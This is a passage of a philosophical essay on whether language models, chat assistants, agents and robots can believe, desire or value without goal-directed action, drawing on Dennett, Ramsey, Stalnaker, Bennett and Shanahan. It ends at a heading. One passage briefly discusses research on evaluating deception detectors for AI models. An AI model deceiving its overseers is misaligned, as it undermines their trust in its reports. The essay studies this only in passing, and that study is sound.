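# Whether AI Systems Can Believe, Desire or Value Without Goal-Directed Activity

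## What are belief, desire and valuing, and which AI systems are in question?

A language model can produce the sentence "the door is locked" because those words are a likely continuation of the text before them. A chat assistant can produce the same sentence in reply to a user who has described a handle that will not turn. A robot can produce it after trying the handle. We more readily say that the robot believes the door is locked than that the language model or the chat assistant does. What would each system have to be like for the word "believes" to apply?

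Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that "believes", "wants" and "values" apply only to something that perceives a world, pursues goals in it and has something at stake there. If they are right, a trained language model has no beliefs or desires until somebody builds it into a system that acts. Others look for belief in the network's internal states or in patterns of verbal behaviour, and don't think the model has to be part of such a system first. Much of the dispute is about goal-directed activity, meaning behaviour that changes with circumstances so as to bring about some outcome. For example, a robot engages in goal-directed activity when it finds the front door locked and goes round to the back.

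### Belief, desire and valuing

Beliefs and desires are about things. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a term that can be confusing because the property has nothing to do with acting on purpose. A belief or desire can be about something that doesn't exist, as when a child wants a unicorn.

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, and a person keeps them while asleep. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it is mistaken if the world is not that way. A desire represents how things are to be and inclines its holder to bring that about. *Desire* (Pettit 1998) describes an influential account that identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action, whatever it feels like. On the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of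 Philosophy entry on desire ranks as the most widely held theory, someone who desires tea is disposed to get herself some, and her warm thoughts about tea are a side effect.

Philosophers usually distinguish belief from desire by "direction of fit". A belief should match the world. If I believe the door is locked and it is open, I am mistaken and should give up the belief. A desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. If I want the door locked and it is open, I have made no mistake, but I have a reason to lock it. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* gives the standard labels, mind-to-world for belief and world-to-mind for desire.

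The blog essay *Pleasure and Desire* disputes this contrast. It argues that desires represent the value of the options under consideration and can get that value right or wrong, just as beliefs can get facts wrong. On this view, world-to-mind fit belongs to the intentions that desires produce and to an urge to move, which is one part of desire. Desire is then less closely tied to action than the definition above implies, so anyone who relies on that definition to deny that an inactive system has desires should first defend it.

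To value something is to care about it or consider it worthwhile, in a way that can endorse or oppose one's own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but value being free of the habit. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a similar distinction that Chris Heathwood draws between senses of "want", on which a person can be disposed to pursue something without finding it appealing. Philosophers disagree about what must be added to a disposition to make it valuing, and whether that addition involves feeling. For now, the relevant point is that a system could pursue an outcome without valuing it.

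### Three theories of belief

Dispositionalists hold that to believe the door is locked is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways, such as reaching for a key, answering "locked" when asked, and being surprised if the door swings open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a hypothetical alien of unknown construction, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. A dispositionalist can credit him with beliefs about field goals without knowing his internal structure. But a single belief determines very little behaviour. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, and a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 might never have shown it. Many dispositionalists therefore mention other beliefs and desires when describing the dispositions, as Robert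 Stalnaker does in defining belief and desire in terms of each other. Some also include private thoughts and feelings. Eric Schwitzgebel's version counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a machine that acted and reasoned in the right ways but felt nothing would be a borderline case of belief.

For interpretationists, a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as rational. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) contrasts three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from its material and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume it will work as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to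 believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett counts anything as a believer in the fullest sense if this last strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He excludes a lectern because treating it as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there adds nothing to what we could already predict. Anyone can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but Dennett holds that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

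Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal representation that plays a particular role in the system, being available for drawing conclusions and for working out how to get what one wants. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought, while others have compared them to maps. Fred Dretske started from bacteria with internal magnets that guide them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water. The magnets represent something because they have the function of indicating a direction, but Dretske thought an organism has beliefs only if it has an integrated set of such indicators, acquired partly by learning and poised to guide behaviour. A theory about inner structure can therefore still include behaviour in the role that defines belief, and representationalists disagree about how much behaviour that role requires.

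### From a network to a robot

"Language model" now covers several different things. In the strict sense, as Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London explains, it is a mathematical function. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, calls this the "bare-bones LLM" (for "large language model"), and "bare model" will do as a shorter name. The function takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next:

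P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given the text "I turned the handle, but the door was", a language model might assign a high probability to "locked" and a lower one to "stuck". It does nothing more until another program uses those numbers.

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe both stages in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its error in predicting the next token in a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further, first on examples of prompts with good responses and then on responses that people have ranked.

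"Bare model" and "base model" are easy to confuse. The network from a finished chat assistant, taken on its own, is a bare model but not a base model, because it has had post-training. A base model is no longer bare once a program repeatedly draws words from it. The argument that a purely passive thing cannot believe applies to bare models, whatever their training, whereas the argument that prediction is the wrong sort of training applies to base models and is one that post-training might overcome.

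A chat assistant runs a language model inside two loops. The inner loop draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until a reply is complete. The outer loop alternates between these replies and the user's messages. Post-training steers the replies towards those of one helpful character. Shanahan grants that this gives us behaviour to talk about, and that it is natural to say loosely that such a system "thinks" this or that, but he still declines to use "belief" without caveats. A person asked whether a nearby pot is full can go and look, but a simple chat assistant has only the user's description to go on.

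An AI agent can find things out because the program around its model lets it call tools, for example to retrieve a web page or run code. The program then feeds the results back to the model and continues towards the goal of the task. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a written backstory and a growing file of observations. The program uses a language model to rate the importance of these memories, generalise from them and draw up a plan for the day, which can be revised as events occur. One inhabitant, whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them all and asked what activities they would like. The memories and plans are stored in files outside the network, so the model itself retains none of them between calls.

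A robot controller can try the handle because it connects a model to a camera and motors, or to their equivalents for an avatar in a virtual world. Shanahan presents the sequence of systems as gradually approaching what he calls the "natural home" of the word "belief", the activity of creatures that change what they do and say after finding something out. He does not specify a point in the sequence at which belief begins.

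The sequence is useful, but it adds several things at once. An agent that repairs software pursues a task without having a body, while a model that captions photographs takes in images but has no task beyond the caption. If belief needs contact with the world and desire needs a goal, a real system could meet one requirement without the other, so whether it has beliefs and whether it has desires would have to be judged separately.

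### Thermostats and wishful names

People argued about applying mental words to machines long before language models existed. John McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. His example was a thermostat that turns the heat on one degree below its setting and off one degree above. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He conceded that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and he defended the ascription partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. He also held that the thermostat has no opinion about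 whether the heat is on and does not understand the concept "too cold", which belongs to our language.

McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for the statement that a machine in state s believes the sentence p, and proposed standards for judging a whole assignment of beliefs at once. The beliefs should include the more obvious consequences of one another, change in sensible ways, for instance through observation, and be fairly consistent. There should be no more of them than the machine's behaviour and changes of state require, so stones have none. A machine believes p if every reasonably good assignment attributes that belief to it. McCarthy doesn't require goals, but including them strengthens the test, since one can then ask whether the machine does what it believes will achieve them. He also suggested that a program might treat books as having a passive kind of knowledge. Shanahan similarly accepts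 talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model, but finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive.

Dennett grants for the sake of argument that a thermostat has beliefs, but points out that the same device, wired differently, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little makes its states about temperature. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets out a stricter test, the "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and no single physiological mechanism covers just those cases. What unites them is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. An individual thermostat seems to fail this test, because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. McCarthy argued on the other side that mechanisms vary across all possible thermostats, while the three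 beliefs and the goal stay the same. That makes the ascription informative about thermostats as a class, but does much less to show that an individual thermostat believes anything.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had already attacked a different habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), that of naming parts of a program after the abilities the programmer hopes to produce. The web essay *wishful mnemonics* (2023), which takes its title from his phrase, reproduces the central passage. In it, McDermott argues that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" begs the question and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott suggests that he call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

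McDermott's test does not contradict McCarthy, who ascribes mental qualities to a machine based on what its states do, not what its designer called them. The test also applies to newer systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe language agents as having files that record their beliefs and desires. If those files were named G0034 and G0035 instead, the case for beliefs and desires would have to rest on how the program uses them, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do argue from that use. Deflationary labels can also assume what is in dispute. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer from the fact that developers train a model to predict tokens that it does nothing else.

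### Two claims about goal-directed activity

The view that belief and desire need goal-directed activity can mean two things. The constitutive claim is that such activity is part of what believing or desiring is, so nothing could believe or desire without it. The weaker, evidential claim is that we cannot tell what, if anything, a system believes or desires unless it engages in such activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief draws the same distinction for humans, where being disposed to act as though something is true may be tantamount to believing it or may be only an outward sign of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, borrowing from William Child, also distinguish two forms of interpretationism. One holds that being interpretable as a believer is what makes something a believer, and the other holds only that the two always go together.

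Arguments for the constitutive claim often establish only the evidential one. Suppose a bare model gives "locked" a high probability. We can't tell from that number whether the network represents a fact about a door, continues a detective story or follows a common phrase, and watching it act might settle the matter. That is a good reason to be cautious about what the model believes. But concluding that it believes nothing requires the further premise that there is no more to belief than what action would reveal. Some dispositionalists and interpretationists accept that premise, though they may count producing sentences as action. A representationalist can reject it and point to a person who has just become paralysed but still believes the door is locked.

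The evidential and constitutive claims would have different implications if researchers could reliably read a network's internal states. If the evidential claim is right, researchers could use those readings instead of behaviour to identify beliefs, and might find a belief in a model that had never acted. If the constitutive claim is right, they could find at most part of a belief in such a model.

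## Why would believing and desiring depend on acting towards goals?

The case for the constitutive claim starts from how belief and desire combine to produce action. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, and her wish to stay dry leads her to take one only if she expects rain. In general, belief guides action given what one desires, and desire moves one to act given what one believes. Each of these descriptions mentions the other state, which suggests that nothing could have beliefs without desires, or desires without beliefs. Both also mention action, which suggests that nothing could have either state unless it could act, and so that a bare model would have neither.

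### Steering and trying to get

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey called a belief a "map by which we steer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) traces the thought to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who held that beliefs guide our actions. Ramsey concluded from it that a general belief, such as the belief that all swans are white, must be a rule for making further judgements, roughly "if I meet a swan, I shall regard it as white". It can't be an endless list of beliefs about individual swans, because nobody could take in an endless map or steer by it.

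Ramsey did not think that guiding behaviour was enough for belief in the sense that interested him. *The Next Swan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that he set aside habits of response, such as an animal's avoiding a food it has learned is harmful, and focused on beliefs that people hold consciously and express in words or images. His comparison of beliefs to maps also leaves room for disagreement about passive systems. People steer by a map only when they have somewhere to go, but the map can be right or wrong about where a river is even if nobody is using it.

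Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". A dog that smells meat behind a door tries to get it by scratching and snuffling round the edges. Anscombe distinguished wanting from wishing, hoping and the feeling of desire, and held that someone who does nothing towards getting a thing does not want it in her sense. She also held that wanting requires more than movement towards the thing. The dog has to know, or at least suppose, that the meat is there, so she thought that we ascribe this sort of knowledge and wanting together.

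People often want things they are not trying to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango when she has none and can't face going to the shop. Her case fits the simple theory of desire as a disposition to act, since she can be disposed to get a mango without trying to. But a woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, and she may not want to. Defenders of the approach therefore say that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Janet qualifies, because she would go to the fridge if she thought there was a mango in it. The woman with the stutter doesn't, because her stuttering does not depend on any belief that it will produce a stutter. This kind of theory therefore needs the connection between desire and belief to distinguish desires from tics.

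### Two definitions that need each other

Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984), which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, defines belief and desire as dispositions to act. Someone desires P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if her beliefs were true. She believes P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true. These definitions allow for mistaken beliefs. If a man who wants to stay dry reaches into a dark cupboard for a walking stick, thinking it is an umbrella, his action still fits the definitions because it would keep him dry if he were right.

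Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire each use the word that the other defines, but this need not make them empty. We can work out a person's beliefs and desires together from what the person is disposed to do, just as we can solve x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 together to get x = 6 and y = 4. If a thing has no dispositions to act, neither definition applies to it, and the constitutive claim follows.

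The definitions tend to exclude passive systems but can include very simple active ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that on Stalnaker's theory, and on a similar one from Ruth Barcan Marcus, a simple program trained by reward could have beliefs, as long as it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. They also count verbal behaviour as acting. Someone who accepts the definitions might deny that a bare model has beliefs but still have to consider whether a program that uses it to produce sentences is already acting.

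### What an umbrella reveals

The trouble with working out beliefs and desires together is that one action often fits many combinations of them. Suppose that a person takes an umbrella whenever

p × W > C

where p is the probability she gives to rain, W is the cost to her of getting wet, and C is the cost of carrying the umbrella. Ana puts the probability of rain at only 0.3 but would hate a soaking, which would cost her 10. Ben puts it at 0.9 but would mind much less, at a cost of 2.5. If carrying an umbrella costs each of them 2, Ana compares 3 with 2, Ben compares 2.25 with 2, and they both take one. An onlooker who saw them leave could not tell which of them dreads the rain and which of them expects it.

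A heavier umbrella would show the onlooker that Ana and Ben differ. If the burden of carrying it rises to 2.5, Ana still takes hers, because the probability she gives to rain (p) times how bad she thinks getting wet would be (W) is 3. Ben leaves his at home, because his product is only 2.25. The onlooker still can't tell whether they differ in belief, in desire or in both. Cleo, whose p is 0.6 and whose W is 5, also arrives at 3, so she would do just what Ana does with any umbrella, light or heavy. Trying more umbrellas can reveal only the product of p and W, never the belief and the desire separately.

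In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Ramsey showed how other choices could separate them. Offer Ana a ticket that wins a prize if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose that she values the prize at 10 and finds the ticket exactly as attractive as a certain gain of 3. Her probability for rain is then

p = (3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.3

Cleo would accept no less than a certain gain of 6. The prize has to be worth the same whatever the weather, so a picnic would not work.

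This calculation needs a scale for Ana's values, and Ramsey had to construct one without assuming any probabilities. He looked for something the person does not care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. If she prefers one prize to another but doesn't mind which of them goes with heads and which with tails, she must think heads and tails equally likely. The value of the gamble to her is then exactly halfway between the values of the two prizes, and repeating the procedure fills in the rest of the scale. The scale still has no natural unit, because Ana would make all the same choices if everything mattered ten times as much to her.

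A forecasting program that only prints "0.3" supplies a value for p, but it has no W or C and makes no choice in which one could outweigh the other. The person who reads the forecast and decides about the umbrella supplies her own W and C. We could say that the program hates rain or loves it, and nothing it did would count as evidence against us. The case for saying that it has beliefs is somewhat stronger, because its forecast can be accurate or inaccurate. A follower of Stalnaker will reply that even an accurate number is not a degree of belief unless it disposes the program to do something. The corresponding number in a bare model is further from a belief about the weather, since it is the probability that the word "rain" comes next in a text.

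Ramsey's method does not prove that belief is nothing but a pattern of choices. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript of 1929, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of the probabilities his method assigns. He came to regard them as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. On that reading, Ana's bets show whether her choices are consistent, but we need a further argument to say what state of mind lies behind them.

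### Bennett's triangle and Davidson's interpreter

Jonathan Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, considered how we can attribute beliefs and desires to an animal that can't take part in Ramsey's bets. He connected belief, desire and behaviour in a triangle, in which an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants. We can therefore infer what it wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. This allows absurd interpretations to fit the facts. If an animal screams when an eagle appears, we could say that it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle fall dead. If the animal then runs away, we can invent another belief to explain that.

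Bennett offered two ways to prevent this sort of invention. We can tie an animal's beliefs to its surroundings, because we can find out what it can detect. We can also assume that its basic desires stay much the same, apart from changes we can explain, as when a hungry animal has just eaten its fill. An animal whose basic desires changed quickly and without outward sign would be impossible to predict, and Bennett thought evolution had produced no such animals.

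Bennett used the idea behind the unity condition, which the thermostat seemed to fail, to decide whether beliefs and desires belong in the explanation at all. In his example, an animal gives a certain cry whenever a black patch appears in a clear sky. The cry could be a reflex. But suppose the animal gives the same cry in response to dozens of other sights, sounds and smells, which have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a predator. No single link between a stimulus and a response covers all these occasions, but the belief that a predator is nearby does. Even then, Bennett did not credit the animal with that belief in isolation. He began with a belief about means and ends, that crying out will keep its companions safe, and brought in the belief about the predator to explain it. His account therefore includes beliefs about how things are only through beliefs about what to do.

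Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, applied the same condition to a chameleon catching a fly with its tongue. If one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, he thought we should stop saying that the chameleon wants the fly. He considered this a matter of degree, with many cases in between. Ned Block had described a vending machine that gives a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another, and he compared the second state to a desire for a nickel. Bennett objected that the machine does not qualify even loosely, since it never does anything because it "thinks" that doing so will bring it a nickel. An internal state is therefore not a desire just because it changes a system's output. This matters for a network, where almost every internal state changes the output somehow.

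Bennett deliberately left language out of his account. He argued that we can recognise that a speaker means something only because we can discover some of what she thinks and wants without relying on her words. If he is right, we can't avoid the triangle by asking people what they think and want.

Donald Davidson was most interested in the problem as it arises in speech. Suppose that a stranger looks at the sky and utters a sentence we don't understand. We could work out its meaning from her beliefs, or her beliefs from its meaning, but we know neither. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Davidson's conclusion that an interpreter who starts from scratch has to produce a theory of belief and a theory of meaning at the same time. He later added desire, proposing that the interpreter start from which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true and use a method derived from Ramsey's to work out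 her beliefs, desires and meanings together. To limit the possible answers, he assumed that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world she shares with her interpreter. This assumption raises its own difficulties for text predictors.

Bennett's and Davidson's arguments are about how an observer can work out what someone believes and desires. They show that behaviour never reveals a person's beliefs without assumptions about their desires, or their desires without assumptions about their beliefs. This does not by itself show that there is no belief where there is no behaviour to interpret. To reach that conclusion, Davidson added the premise that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs. Anyone who doubts this premise can accept the rest of his account of interpretation and still reject the claim that having beliefs depends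 on having behaviour to interpret.

### Wanting what we can do nothing about

Many desires don't seem to involve a disposition to act. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, lists wanting to fly like a bird, wanting the past to have been different and wanting the sun to shine on some remote future date. A defender of the action-based theory may say these are only wishes, but Milligan replies that an idle-looking desire can have "borrowed seriousness". Suppose your closest friend has spent years on a theory about a substance on a distant planet. You want her to be right, so once you understand the theory, you want the substance to be what she says it is. You may have no interest in the substance for its own sake and no way of affecting it, but the desire is still real because it takes its seriousness from your friendship.

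Trying to satisfy some desires would frustrate them. A parent may want her daughter to pass an exam on her own, and a candidate may want a committee to choose him without his having to do anything. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, calls these "self-passive" desires. If wanting something entailed being disposed to bring it about, the parent would be disposed to interfere, and so to prevent what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire credits Wall with a possible defence of the action-based theory, which is that people with such desires do have the disposition but are unlikely to act on it if they are moderately reasonable.

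Another defence is that the grieving or wishful person *would* act if she thought that something could be done. Milligan considers this too easy, because with enough conditions we could attribute to anyone a disposition to do anything. Gandhi, for example, would have had a disposition to mass murder, since he would have tried it if he had come to think it desirable and had the opportunity. Milligan therefore holds that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include a change in what someone thinks desirable or in what she thinks would bring it about. On his view, a person who would acquire such a belief at the right moment has only a disposition to acquire a disposition. He reports that some of Strawson's commentators regard this distinction as a quibble, and cites Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998).

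The example of Gandhi supports only half of Milligan's rule. Gandhi would become a murderer only if we changed what he values, but to make a thirsty woman go into the next room, we need only tell her that there is water there. It seems natural to say that she was already disposed to go wherever she thought the water was. Helpless desires may involve a similar disposition, but they are still a problem for any theory that assigns each desire its own practicable course of action. Everyone in these examples acts on many other desires, so the examples don't show whether something that never acted on any desire could have one.

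### Weather Watchers, super-spartans and paralysis

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent beings rooted to the surface of their planet. They have sensations, thoughts and beliefs, and they hope for some kinds of weather and dread others. But they can't move or signal, and they aren't even disposed to, because they have never had the bodily or mental equipment for it. If we can make sense of such creatures, it seems that wanting can't consist in being disposed to act.

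Neil Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks that the story succeeds against that view, but he disagrees with Strawson's alternative, which connects desire with pleasure and displeasure. Roughley asks us to imagine that the Weather Watchers also lose their capacity for these feelings. They could still set standards for the weather ("let it rain") and notice whether it met them, just as an office cleaner can want to empty a bin without looking forward to it. Roughley takes setting such standards to be the core of wanting, though he admits that we might not ordinarily call what remains "wanting".

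A dispositionalist has a good reply to both of them. It is part of the story that the Weather Watchers have desires, and she can ask what makes this true. A Weather Watcher that thinks of rain might be hoping for it, expecting it or only picturing it. With people, we could tell by how they act, since those who expect rain might bring in the washing. But this reply doesn't quite defeat the example, because the Weather Watchers' thoughts could differ in other ways. When the clouds clear, a creature that expected rain stops expecting it, while one that hoped for rain may go on hoping. The directions of fit of the two states would lead us to expect this difference, which doesn't depend on either creature moving.

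If the Weather Watchers persuade us because they feel glad or disappointed, their story does not support the claim that an unfeeling program could have desires without acting. Elsewhere in the book, Strawson defines a mental being as one that has experiences and concludes that only experiencing beings have mental properties. He presents the underlying idea as an intuition and says he is not arguing for it.

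Hilary Putnam's super-spartans look similar but test a different claim. Putnam invented them in the 1960s to attack the view that talk of pain is really talk of behaviour. They have trained themselves to suppress every wince and groan, though they will say calmly that they are in pain. He then imagined a stricter community whose members won't even admit to knowing what pain is. These cases show that someone can be in pain and behave as if she were not, and we could tell the same story about people who hide all their beliefs on some subject. But the super-spartans hide their pain because they want to live up to an ideal and believe that groaning would betray it, so we still explain their silence by what they believe and want, in line with Bennett's triangle. The example therefore refutes theories that match each state of mind with its own behaviour, but not the claim that a believer must be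 capable of acting.

People with total paralysis are closer to the Weather Watchers, because they can't move. But Milligan points out that a paralysed person plausibly keeps her dispositions. She is still an agent, though an incapacitated one, and her situation is frustrating partly because her dispositions no longer lead to action. Similarly, a glass packed in foam is still fragile. This reply works well for someone who has lived an active life, and it also works for someone paralysed from birth, provided that her brain still forms intentions that would move a healthy body. Strawson's harder case is a person whose neurological injury removes the dispositions themselves.

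One version of the action-based theory can account even for that injury. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau identify desires by their function, which is to produce action, so a desire might not dispose its owner to do anything and still be a desire, as a stopped heart is still a heart. The injured person has states whose function is to produce action, however badly they now do it. The Weather Watchers have none, unless they evolved from ancestors that could move. But denying them desires on this ground implies that two creatures with exactly the same thoughts could differ in whether they want rain because only one of them had mobile ancestors. Many people will find that harder to accept than the idea that the Weather Watchers have desires.

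A trained language model has never lost an ability to act, so the reply about paralysis doesn't carry over to it directly. Someone might still say that the model is disposed to act because it would do so if a programmer connected it to the right tools. Against this, Milligan adopts Strawson's rule that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning that thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if somebody first arranged it into a person. Whether the rule applies to a language model depends on whether connecting it to tools turns it into an agent. Connecting it is more like unpacking the glass if the network already contains everything needed to choose means to an end, and more like arranging the chemicals if the surrounding program supplies the goals and keeps track of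 them.

### Could thinking be a way of acting?

Defenders of the constitutive claim can also argue that the Weather Watchers do act. A Weather Watcher that tries to remember last spring's storms, or works out whether the wind will change, seems to be doing something that it could do well or badly and could stop doing. If reasoning and attending are actions, the Weather Watchers are agents, and so is a paralysed woman doing mental arithmetic. Milligan notes that Strawson's target was narrower, since by "action" Strawson meant overt public behaviour, which he contrasted with the kind of action that mental arithmetic involves.

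Strawson later argued that little of our thinking is action even in the wider sense. According to *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017), he restricted mental action to acts of will and to "catalysis", the mental preparation that puts us in a position to receive thoughts. I can set myself to recall a name, for example, but the name then comes or doesn't. Seli objects that Strawson's case is strongest only if mental action has to be under our direct control, which is too much to ask. We do reach many results by doing something else first. I can't lower my pulse just by deciding to, but I can lower it by sitting down and breathing slowly, and that is certainly something I do.

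Even Strawson's restricted view may be enough to make the Weather Watchers agents, since they could prepare themselves to think about tomorrow's clouds. The constitutive claim would then survive, but it would be less useful to people who want to deny beliefs to a bare model. Pointing out that the model has no body, tools or choices to make would no longer be enough. They would also have to show that nothing in its internal processing amounts to directing thought towards an end. The fact that engineers call one component of these models "attention" doesn't show that the models direct thought, just as McDermott argued that calling a routine "UNDERSTAND" doesn't show that it understands. It is also hard to see why computing one probability distribution should count as pursuing an outcome merely because it takes many steps. But one would still have to examine how the network works to find out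 whether it is passive.

### How much of the argument is left

The claim that wanting requires believing is well supported. Roughley, who denies that wanting requires either action or feeling, still accepts it, because something can't hold that the world is to be a certain way without some conception of how the world could be. He adds that the converse, that believing requires wanting, is arguably false, and it is certainly harder to establish. A being that kept track of the weather, revised its expectations when the wind changed and didn't care about any of it would be strange, but I can't find a contradiction in the idea. Stalnaker excludes such a being by mentioning desires in his definition of belief, so that definition can't be our reason for thinking the being is impossible.

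The argument from what belief does to what it must be able to do has a similar gap. Functionalists identify a mental state by its typical causes and effects, and, as Roughley remarks, these effects need only be characteristic. That beliefs typically guide action in creatures that act doesn't show that a creature with no actions to guide has no beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) holds that nearly every theory explains belief and desire by internal representations, dispositions to act, or both, and that representations alone are not sufficient. If they are not, there is a strong case for the constitutive claim. But whether they are sufficient depends on which theory of belief is true, and the interdependence of belief and desire does not settle that. The constitutive claim is therefore more secure for desire than for belief, though the Weather Watchers remain a challenge to it even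 for desire.

The evidential claim is more plausible. Ana and Cleo behave alike with every umbrella, so telling them apart by their behavior takes a different kind of choice. With a person we could also ask, but asking a language model raises the difficulty again. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that a model confined to conversation has no strong distinction between acting and communicating. We can easily catch such a model contradicting something it said earlier, but if it takes no other actions, it isn't obvious what evidence should decide which assertion gives its true belief.

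Bennett's protections against absurd interpretations are weaker here too. As the same paper notes, we can reasonably guess that an animal is concerned with feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, but researchers dispute which drives, if any, a language model has. The paper suggests that text-only models in text-only settings may be mostly unsuitable for producing unambiguous cases of deception, and that researchers may need more complex set-ups in which models act. They could start by varying what is at stake for a model, as the heavier umbrella did for Ana and Ben. Researchers might still find a belief by examining the network itself, but they would need some reason, other than the model's own statements, to call one internal state a belief and another a passing repetition of someone else's words.

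## Must a believer be in touch with the world its beliefs are about?

The Weather Watchers can't act, but they can see the sky, and they stop expecting rain when it clears. That may be why it seems natural to say they have beliefs. A bare model receives only text, which could be a weather report, a poem or a lie. So one might accept that believers needn't act and still deny that a bare model has beliefs, because it isn't in touch with the things its words are about.

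### Bob, BOT and the pot

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines that Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. He is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, a question-answering program built around a language model, and gets the same answer. She might say that Bob and BOT both knew. Shanahan asks whether "knew" would mean the same thing in both cases.

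Bob understands that the question comes from Alice and that his answer will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can test his answer against something outside him by looking at a map, asking someone better informed or trying to reason it out. BOT instead puts Alice's question after a short script in which a clever and knowledgeable AI answers a few simple questions correctly, and the model continues the script. "Burundi" is a likely continuation, but nothing in this process checks it against a map.

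Shanahan considers the model separately from the program that contains it. One could say that the model knows "Burundi" is likely to follow the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but this is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Otherwise, a model that continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little" would know "that twinkle twinkle little", which makes no sense. It does make sense to ask whether the whole program has beliefs, but Shanahan's answer for BOT is still no, because BOT can't use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do.

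His principle is that nothing counts as a belief about the world we share, in the fullest sense, unless its holder can update beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world. The condition applies to the believer, not to each belief, so Bob need not have visited Burundi or ever check this particular answer. He only needs to be able to check things and change his mind.

In his note of November 2024, Shanahan denies holding the view, which some readers had attributed to him, that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and so can't have beliefs. When he says that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that it is not always appropriate to use the word "belief" about what such a system says, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. A footnote in the original paper had already explained that to ask whether something "really" has beliefs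 is to ask whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about it.

In his example, a person can look into a pot, but a simple chat program can't. What the person says and does next depends on what she saw. He means this example to show the kind of situation in which the word "belief" was originally used.

A word can be extended to new things without being misused. A "computer" was once a person who did calculations, and now the word properly applies to machines. Shanahan's argument gets its force from what the word "belief" leads us to expect, rather than from the word's original use. If we hear that Bob believes the pot is full, we expect him to stop saying so once he has looked in and seen the bottom. If we have no reason to expect anything similar of a program, saying it "believes" the pot is full will mislead people about what it will do.

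### Davidson's interrogator

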